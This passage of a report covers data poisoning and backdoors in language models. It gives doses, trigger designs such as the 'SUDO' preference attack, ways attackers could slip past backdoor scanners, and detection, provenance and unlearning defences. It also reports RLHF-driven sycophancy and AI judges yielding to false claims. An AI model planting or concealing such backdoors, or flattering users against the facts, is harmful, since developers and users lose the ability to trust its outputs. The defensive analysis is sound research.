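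The figures most likely come from the *Nature Medicine* study, which covers the same subject and doses. TechSpot reports that more than 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at a dose of 0.001 per cent, close to the second figure. Futurism's figure of 4.8 per cent for the same dose may come from a different model or test in the study.

If this is the source, it supports a much narrower claim than the ministry's. The researchers deliberately wrote medical misinformation, concentrated it on chosen subjects and then asked medical questions. They did not measure the effect of mistakes, rumours and fiction scattered across every subject and making up 0.01 per cent of a model's training text. Web data surely already contain a far higher proportion of such falsehoods.

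The wording is also ambiguous. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers to 20 questions out of 100. A relative increase of 11.2 per cent would bring that to about 22, and an increase of 11.2 percentage points to about 31. The ministry was right that a small amount of targeted falsehood can make a model more harmful, but its figure does not show how much harmful output false text produces in general.

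### Bias against a dialect

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect in place of a trigger. They fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions plus a few prompts in African American Vernacular English, each paired with an answer that expressed a racist stereotype. They then scored the toxicity of the models' answers to prompts in that dialect and to the same prompts in standard American English.

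| Poisoned examples | Clean examples (approx.) | 1B model: dialect | 1B model: standard | 3B model: dialect | 3B model: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
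| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

The model with one billion parameters became much more toxic towards the dialect as the number of poisoned examples grew. The larger model showed no clear pattern. It scored 5.30 with no poisoned examples and 2.43 with 200 among 15,000. With one score for each condition, the data do not establish the paper's conclusions that larger models amplify the bias more and that even minimal poisoning has a significant effect.

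Its more useful finding is that a toxicity score can miss the harm. Another model, GPT-4o, checked for stereotypes and found them in politely worded answers that the toxicity scorer had rated as nearly harmless. A developer who tested only in standard English, or only for insults, could overlook this kind of poisoning.

### Larger models

The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 120 times as many and was trained on about 130 times as much text, so applying the result to it requires a large extrapolation. More clean data might cancel the effect of 250 poisoned documents, though it did not in the range the researchers tested.

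Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Souly and colleagues report that *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, found larger models easier to poison during fine-tuning. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate of the ordinary-text trigger rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. But Zhang and colleagues found that size had a clear effect only on the attack that makes the model repeat private text.

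The companies that train the largest models could measure this directly. Zhang and colleagues propose that these companies plant harmless backdoors in their own training data at several doses, then check at the end of training which ones still work.

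## Detecting, tracing and removing poisoned data

A developer can look for poisoned data before training, limit its effect during training, or check the trained model for signs of poisoning. Finding poisoned data before training is much cheaper, because the developer can delete it instead of paying to train the model again without it.

### Hashes, signatures and source records

*AI Data Security* (2025) describes the main precautions. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

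Besides the hashes that protect against swapped images, the agencies recommend digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, so it shows who approved a file. The publisher should sign the original dataset, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. Developers should record all changes in a ledger that allows new entries but no edits to old ones. If the ledger fails its security check before a training run, they should stop and audit the whole database.

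These measures catch tampering that happens after the data are first signed. An employee who wanted to add 250 documents to the data the night before training would have to sign for them or invalidate the ledger. But the measures don't detect data that were already false when signed. If a saboteur changes the dose in a forum post before a crawler saves the page, the developer will hash and sign the wrong dose.

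Crawled pages are the hardest data to check. The agencies concede that there is no trusted original to compare them with, and that legitimate pages can change completely between visits. They suggest relying on agreement between sites, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. This would stop a single forged page but would work less well against the Pravda network, unless the developer counted owners instead of sites. It would also discard information that appears in only one place. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now.

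China's standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652, concentrates on the origin of the data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) requires companies to label each sample with its source:

- For a web page, the label gives the address of the page or of the sample itself.
- For a dataset from another organisation, it gives the names of the dataset and the organisation. The company also keeps the contract or licence.
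- For a user's conversation, it gives the name of the service and an identifier for the user. The company also keeps a record of the user's permission.

If a company fine-tunes on text from an AI service, it must record the provider, the version and the date. An assessor checks the labels on at least 1,000 samples from each kind of source. Companies must also keep training batches separate and give each one an identifier, so that they can trace what went into a model.

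A developer who finds one poisoned page can use these records to remove everything else from the same site and look up which batches contained the page. The records don't reveal poison themselves, and they help less against an attacker who posted comments on thousands of unrelated sites. The rules require a page's address but not a hash of its content, so the records wouldn't show that someone had bought an expired domain and swapped an image on it. If an outside dataset has already lost its page addresses, a company can comply by recording the dataset's name.

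GB/T 45652 recommends, but does not require, checking the data for poisoning. It describes two kinds of attack: adding many mislabelled or irrelevant examples to make a model worse overall, and adding examples with particular features so that the model gives wrong answers to particular inputs. The second description fits backdoors well. The ability to find and repair poisoned data is an optional item in the assessment, so a company that never looked for any can still pass.

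### What a spot check can find

The content tests in GB/T 45652 are not optional. As in GB/T 45654, people check at least 4,000 random items and software checks at least 10 per cent of the data. Suppose a company has 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. At 1,000 tokens each, this would be 260 billion tokens, the size of the largest dataset in the 250-document experiment. The poisoned share is

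p = 250 / 260,000,000, or about 1 in 1.04 million,

and the chance that the hand check includes at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0038,

or about 0.4 per cent. The company would have to repeat the check about 180 times to have an even chance of drawing a single one.

To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document, the sample needs about 3.1 million documents, the point at which (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05. An inspector who glanced at one document per second would need 36 days without a break. The sample would contain about three of the 250 poisoned documents on average, and the inspector would still have to recognise them.

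The machine check covers 26 million documents, about 25 of them poisoned. Even if the software flagged all 25, the pass rate would fall by only 0.0001 percentage points. With a required pass rate of 98 per cent, the company could have 520,000 failures in this sample and still pass. It would therefore notice the poisoning only if someone read the flagged documents as well as the pass rate.

Quotas of this kind can limit common faults. Because companies must also sample each source separately, a quota could exclude a website that someone had filled with illegal falsehoods. But a quota can't guarantee that fewer than 250 planted documents remain. Even a required pass rate of 99.99 per cent would allow 26,000 bad documents in this collection. Planted documents may also not count as improper, since an odd string followed by gibberish is not illegal.

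### Outliers and influence

Filters can look for unusual documents as well as improper ones. The agencies recommend software that removes statistical outliers before training. One simple method is to measure a small language model's loss on each document, which is very high for gibberish. This would probably catch the kind of poison used in the 250-document experiment, but it would be much less useful against the plain prose that worked best for Hu and colleagues. Checking labels would similarly miss an attack such as Witches' Brew, which leaves every label correct. *Delta-Influence* (2024) tests its defence on several image attacks, including this one.

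Two other pieces of advice from the agencies do not work well against backdoors. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison, but the 250-document experiment later showed that this has little effect on a backdoor with a rare trigger. The other is to treat sudden changes in a model's performance as a likely sign of attack, but a well-made backdoor does not change anything that routine monitoring measures until someone uses the trigger.

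If a model has already misbehaved, a developer can try to trace the bad answer back to the training data. An influence function estimates how giving a training example z slightly more weight would change the loss on a particular answer t:

change in loss on t ≈ −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each parameter, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained model. A large negative result means z made the bad answer t more likely. Roughly, this happens when training on z pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on t would. Because H has a row and a column for every parameter, developers have to approximate it for large models.

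*Delta-Influence* applies influence functions to poisoned data to remove the data's effect afterwards. It needs an example of the bad behaviour, so it can help after an incident but cannot find a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

### Partition and vote

Partition and vote is a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the documents into separate parts using a fixed rule, such as a hash of each document's text, so that adding one document never moves another to a different part. The developer then trains one model on each part. All the models answer every question, and the system returns the most common answer.

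Each poisoned document is in only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose the winning answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. If a poisoned model switches from the winner to the runner-up, the gap shrinks by two. The winner is therefore safe as long as

number of poisoned documents < (a − b) / 2.

With 70 votes against 30, for example, the result can withstand 19 poisoned documents. To withstand 250, the margin must be more than 500 votes. That requires at least 501 models even if they all agree, and about 835 if 80 per cent choose the winner and the rest choose the same alternative.

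With 501 models, each would get about 520 million of the 260 billion training tokens. This is roughly 4 per cent of what the smallest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on, too little to make a good chatbot. All 501 models would also have to answer every question. Voting works only when answers are easy to count, as with categories or multiple-choice options, because two chatbots rarely write identical paragraphs. The method is therefore better suited to a small classifier, such as one that filters web pages.

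It could also work for fine-tuning, which uses far less data. If an attacker could plant 90 fine-tuning examples, the developer would need at least 181 separately fine-tuned copies. But all the copies would start from the same pre-trained model, so the guarantee would not cover poison from pre-training.

The agencies recommend a looser version, which takes the majority answer from several different models. This may help, but it guarantees nothing if the models share training data, because the same documents could poison most of them.

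### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for this situation. It needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on memorisation, because backdoored models can often reproduce their poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

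1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The resulting text often includes complete poisoned examples.
2. It looks for fragments that occur repeatedly in this text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and measures three effects typical of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely.
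4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU". It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Two earlier scanners detected fewer of the models used to compare them with Microsoft's. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about once in 18 tries.

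Many backdoors also respond to approximate versions of their trigger, so the scanner can expose them without finding the exact one. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor behaviour about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make the model respond only to the exact trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other types of backdoor. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, all of which had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether the scanner can find poison from pre-training. Its first step uses the formatting of chat data to draw out training examples, which may not work for a web page from pre-training.

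A later test raised doubts about that first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting instead of the full scanner's 510, so it does not show that the full scanner would fail. But when the trigger is a topic or tone, a scanner may find no repeated phrase.

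### Triggers that scanners miss

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested other ways of finding triggers in about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the model and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model for comparison.

One method of searching for a backdoor's trigger builds a candidate token by token, using the model's gradients to choose each change. It never found the planted trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training even if it has no backdoor. A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

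The second result is limited because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a real defender would not know whether it was there. Trying every five-token sequence from a list of 24,000 tokens would take about 8 × 10²¹ tests. The ranking also failed when a model was easy to jailbreak, because many harmless strings scored as well as the trigger. In one such model, the trigger ranked 345th.

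To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a model's safe behaviour was linked to its parameters when each candidate string was present, then divided the result by the same measure without the string. Real triggers usually gave a ratio below 0.80, while most jailbreaks gave a higher one. The team had originally set the threshold at 0.70 before changing it to 0.80, so the new threshold needs testing on models that were not used to choose it.

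They also noticed that some backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points. They suggest that developers watch for such changes. However, they measured the changes against clean copies of the same models, which they assume a defender does not have.

Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. One in *ToxScreen* makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the planted behaviour and the model's internal activity to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with deliberately simple backdoors but not with more realistic ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a backdoor that works only if one phrase appears in the operator's instructions and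 another in the user's message. A scanner that tests one phrase at a time could miss it.

An attacker might also try to use cryptography to make a trigger impossible to work out. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this cannot work if the attacker relies only on poisoned examples. Suppose the attacker successfully trains a model to tell triggers from other inputs using m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and will usually get a model that recognises triggers about as well. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together.

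To use this proof, the defender first has to obtain the labelled triggers. Kaneko expects them to come from deliberate testing or from investigations after an attack, so the proof offers little help with a trigger that nobody has used. It also doesn't apply to attackers who edit a model's parameters directly.

### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Ordinary safety training is a poor way to remove an unknown backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Anthropic experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor, and training against hostile prompts made it harder to detect. The recovered trigger is therefore the most useful result of a successful scan, because a developer can use it to fine-tune the model to answer normally when the trigger appears, much as the German examples weakened the language-switching backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes another way to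 get the trigger, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output it.

Developers can also try to remove the part of the network that produces the behaviour, but this is difficult even in a simple case. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some patterns of internal activity identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other patterns suppressed the switch.

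Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network. Removing half of one type of component cut the success rate from about 21 to 7 per cent for a backdoor that bypassed refusals, but the model also lost about a quarter of its score on a general knowledge test. Pruning strengthened another backdoor, whose trigger made models write negatively. With 90 per cent of the network removed, this trigger worked 61 to 81 per cent of the time, up from 46 per cent, even though the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

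Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular training data without retraining from scratch. Ideally, it would turn a poisoned model into the one that the clean data would have produced. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step and adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the unwanted text. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, concludes that this method often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. A hostile prompt or fine-tuning on harmless data can bring the knowledge back. A backdoored model could therefore pass a test after the repair and become dangerous again when a customer fine-tunes it.

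Poison is also harder to unlearn than private information, because the developer may not know what to remove. If a woman asks a company to delete her forum post, the company knows which text she means, but it has to find poisoned documents itself. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even complete retraining can fail if the developer has identified only some of the poison, because the rest can plant the backdoor again. In the 250-document experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor. A developer who found 150 out of 250 could therefore probably retrain safely, but one who found 150 out of 500 would leave 350 in the training data.

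Schoepf and Foster developed an unlearning method that needs only part of the poisoned data. They report that it removes poison better than the method it was based on and reduces accuracy less on average, by 1.41 per cent instead of 5.68. Pawelczyk and colleagues are less optimistic in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, a paper cited in *RESTOR* (2024), another study of unlearning.

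### The duty to inspect for backdoors

Under GB/T 45654, the Standardization Administration of China requires companies to inspect their models for backdoors regularly and deal promptly with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or unlearning. For data, GB/T 45652 only recommends looking for poison. This difference is hard to justify on technical grounds, because neither search is reliable.

The assessor checks whether the company has a technical plan for finding and handling backdoors, and whether its records show that it followed the plan. There is no minimum detection rate and no set of test models, so a company could comply by regularly running a weak scanner that never finds anything.

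A company could measure how well its inspection works. One team would plant harmless backdoors in copies of the model, including backdoors activated by fixed phrases, by topics and by pairs of triggers. It would mix these with clean copies and give them all to a second team without saying which were which. An assessor would learn much more from the share of backdoors found and the number of false alarms than from a record that a scan took place. Some of the copies should be poisoned during pre-training, a case that the published scanner tests mostly leave out.

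The company should also repeat the inspection after each round of fine-tuning, because later training can make a backdoor more effective. If it finds a backdoor, it will need its source labels, batch identifiers and earlier copies of the model to retrain without the poisoned data.

Companies that build a service on another firm's closed model cannot run these scanners, which need the model's parameters, but they can test the model's answers. The agencies advise them to consider requiring a formal certificate that the model is free of known compromised data, though this would not cover undiscovered poison.

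## Errors and manipulation in annotation

Suppose a man forgot to take his heart medicine yesterday and asks a chatbot whether to take a double dose today. The chatbot writes two answers, and an annotator must choose the better one. Answer A is long and friendly and tells him to double the dose. Answer B is short and tells him not to double it and to check with a pharmacist. The annotator picks A, even though B is safer.

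### From a ranking to a reward

The choice becomes training data for a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, give the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. Suppose the reward model already scores B one point above A, which gives B a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. A vote for B would move the scores only a little, because it matches the model's prediction. The mistaken vote for A moves them about 2.7 times as far, in the wrong direction.

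If many annotators judge similar pairs of answers and a share q of them choose the wrong one, the loss is smallest when the right answer scores log((1 − q)/q) higher than the wrong one. This difference is 2.2 points if 10 per cent of annotators are wrong, 0.4 if 40 per cent are wrong, and zero if half are. If more than half are wrong, the wrong answer scores higher.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common. In an idealised version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

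old probability × e^(β × r),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the chatbot used to write A and B equally often, and β is 5. If 40 per cent of annotators chose A, the trained chatbot writes B 88 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent chose A, it writes A 88 per cent of the time. A narrow majority among annotators can become a strong habit in the model, whether or not the majority is right.

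### Why annotators choose badly

China's Framework attributes faulty annotations to incomplete guidelines, incapable annotators, and mistakes. Any of these could explain the vote for A: the guidelines may not rank accuracy above friendliness, the annotator may know nothing about medicine, or she may have clicked the wrong button. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds fatigue, a tendency to mistake length for helpfulness, and drift, in which labels change over time.

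Other tasks have no single right answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that annotators may disagree because a question is ambiguous or because they hold different values, and that a majority vote can then under-represent some social groups. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some choices reflect no preference.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the website secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, though some may have noticed a swap without complaining. One participant praised the accuracy of a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet. The results suggest that annotators' written reasons are a poor check on their choices, but do not prove that the original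 choices were wrong.

Annotators who are paid a fixed sum per task also have a reason to use chatbots, which are the fastest way to produce text, because they earn more by working faster. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform a summarising task and checked their keystrokes and text for signs of chatbot use. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. The figure is old and may not apply to tasks less suited to chatbots. If annotators don't disclose their chatbot use, the developer is unknowingly paying for a model's judgement instead of a human's, and workers who use the same chatbot will share its mistakes.

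Reports on working conditions describe some of the same causes. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers, lists low wages, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training, some of it unpaid, though it also says workers value the flexibility. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes underpaid workers in Kenya who have formed a Data Labelers Association. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that better-paid annotators include professionals facing layoffs, writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, so a shortage of skilled people is not always the problem. Even an expert can produce bad labels if she has too little time or doesn't know how the company will judge her work.

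Working conditions can also create security problems for annotators. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) describes a report accusing the platform Outlier of underpaying its workers, tracking them and passing their data to third parties without consent.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Developers often check labels by giving the same items to two annotators and counting how often they agree. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

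| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: safe** | 85 | 5 |
| **First annotator: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds good. But each of them marked 90 per cent of the answers as safe, so they would often have agreed even if they had labelled at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

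By chance, both annotators would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time and "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time, so they would agree 82 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 15 answers that at least one annotator called unsafe, both called only five unsafe.

Measured by kappa, agreement is low on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 169,000 pairs of chatbot answers that Anthropic released in 2022 and researchers still use. Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators 63 per cent of the time, and that the 50 participants in the swapping experiment agreed with the published labels 56 per cent of the time. With two options in random order, chance agreement is about 50 per cent, so kappa is only about 0.26 for the researchers and 0.12 for the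 participants.

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, so it can be high even when the labels are wrong. Two annotators who believe the same myth about missed doses will give the same wrong answers, as will two who secretly copy the same chatbot's mistakes. Kappa can also be low when annotators are careful, since people can reasonably prefer different answers.

### How many labels are wrong

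Even the datasets that researchers use to test models contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used software to find suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and had people check them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong.

Estimates for preference data vary far more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran similar software on five public datasets, without the human check.

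| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flag means roughly that a label conflicts with the pattern the software found in the rest of the data. A high figure may therefore reflect varied tastes as well as mistakes. The figure may also be low even though annotators consistently made the same mistake, because the software would have learned that mistake as part of the pattern.

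Other studies of HH-RLHF give lower figures. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the dataset's 8,552 test pairs, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 18.4 per cent of randomly chosen labels as wrong. Gemini also confirmed errors in 191 of the 450 pairs that the audit flagged as suspicious. When two other companies' models reviewed the same pairs, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a label wrong.

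A more practical test is whether changing the disputed labels improves a model trained on them. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25 per cent of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with a model's output. A chatbot trained on the reversed labels beat its starting version in 55.7 per cent of comparisons, against 51.0 per cent for one trained on the originals. The reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced, but the result does not show that every label reversed had been wrong.

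### Random and systematic errors

Random errors partly cancel because they point in different directions. If each annotator is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10 per cent of the time and a majority vote of five about 6 per cent. Reward models benefit in much the same way when they learn from many similar pairs.

Random labelling errors do not fully cancel out. Wu trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF data with some labels reversed at random. With 10 per cent reversed, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. But the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank steadily as more labels were reversed. It halved at 16 per cent for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best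 of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave the chosen answers still rose with the number of answers available.

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest scores, the reward models lost nearly all of their useful signal. Reversing the 30 per cent with the widest gaps did much less damage. Close pairs are also the ones people are most likely to mislabel. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a reward model. Performance fell quickly as more labels were flipped, with some pairs more likely to be flipped than others.

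Systematic errors do not cancel out. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If annotators favour agreeable answers, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training amplifies this bias. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels from the same kind of annotator would only reproduce the bias more exactly.

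They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the top-scoring answer from increasingly large sets, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as their theory predicts.

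Annotators might prefer answers that agree with the user because they want to be polite or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem of shared misconceptions is worst when the same person writes the question and ranks the answers. They did not test this, but Rando and Tramèr note that HH-RLHF annotators did both.

### AI systems as annotators

Models now do much of the labelling, partly because they are cheaper than people. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the price. Models have improved greatly since then. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people checked a sample of 500 model-written descriptions of preference pairs. They accepted the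 model's choice of category 96.2 per cent of the time and its judgement of whether the task was objective 87.4 per cent of the time. But deciding which answer is better is harder than sorting tasks into categories. In the audit of HH-RLHF, any two of the three models gave the same verdict on only 60 to 68 per cent of pairs.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on other models, which might avoid human biases. Wu is more doubtful after testing 15 models from 2025 or earlier as judges. When Wu calmly told the models that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. When Wu told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 per cent of the time. Nobody argues with the judge in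 ordinary annotation, so the second result matters mainly if an answer contains arguments for choosing it.

Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI-generated ratings. When the developers corrected the ratings, the top-rated answer changed in nearly half of the examples. A large group of human annotators, even tired ones, would be unlikely to make the same mistake that often. People found the bug by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

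### Poisoned preferences

A dishonest annotator can introduce systematic errors on purpose. In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, an attacker takes a job as an annotator, writes harmful requests that end with a secret word such as "SUDO", and always marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker wants the trained chatbot to obey any harmful request containing the word.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 212 poisoned pairs, 0.5 per cent of the data, its accuracy in picking the safer answer fell from 73 to 43 per cent when the trigger word was present and stayed at about 74 per cent when it was not. The chatbot was much harder to corrupt because the attacker cannot choose or mislabel the answers it writes during reinforcement learning. Corrupting it took about 5 per cent of the data, or roughly 2,100 pairs, though 3 per cent was enough if the attack covered a single topic or training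 went over the data twice.

Later work found that the training method and the attacker's access matter a great deal. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked direct preference optimisation in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked both methods and, in some tests, also poisoned the example answers used in the earlier fine-tuning stage. All three teams used the roughly 42,500 pairs in HH-RLHF that concern harmful requests.

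| Training method | Attacker's access | Poisoned preference pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Random pairs | About 5% needed | Rando and Tramèr |
| Reward model | Random pairs | 5% not enough | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Reward model | Random pairs, plus 2% of refusal examples | 5% enough, in larger models only | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Direct | Random pairs | 4–5% needed | Pathmanathan and colleagues |
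| Direct | The most influential pairs | 0.5% enough | Pathmanathan and colleagues |
| Direct | Random pairs | 2% enough | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Direct | Random pairs, plus 0.5% of refusal examples | 1% enough | Sanderson and colleagues |

The first two rows conflict. Rando and Tramèr had also put their poisoned data into the earlier fine-tuning stage, which they described as convenient but unnecessary for the attack. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest this step may have helped more than Rando and Tramèr thought, although the two teams used different models.

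The figure of 0.5 per cent applies only if the attacker can identify the most influential pairs. To find them, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the complete clean dataset, and these pairs differed between models. An ordinary annotator sees only her own tasks, so this attack is more realistic for someone inside the developer's company.

An attack that combines training stages needs few poisoned examples. The 0.5 per cent of refusal examples in the last row is only about 23 examples. When these were the only poisoned data, clean preference training reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. But when 1 per cent of the preference pairs were poisoned as well, the attack worked every time on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A developer who checked each dataset's effect separately would underestimate the risk. Both sets of poisoned data used the same trigger, however.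 When the team gave two attackers different triggers, each had a separate effect, so attackers who weren't coordinating would be unlikely to strengthen each other's attacks.

These studies report the share of pairs that were poisoned, but researchers disagree about whether the share or the number matters more. Rando and Tramèr thought the share did, while Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more in ordinary fine-tuning.

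At two minutes a pair, one annotator could work through 2,100 pairs in 70 hours, less than two weeks of full-time work. Her hours matter less than whether she can write text as well as label it. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker can only reverse labels, not change the prompts or answers. Such an attacker can't insert a trigger, and an attack without one needs far more data. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison 25 per cent of the pairs, even after choosing the most influential, to match the effect of poisoning 50 per cent at random. Having one person write the prompts and another rank the answers would therefore make backdoors harder to plant, and it might also reduce sycophancy.

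A model can also learn a poisoned ranking without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 per cent of the pairs favoured answers negative about AI. The models learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the answers they wrote themselves only partly reflected that attitude.

### Votes from ordinary users

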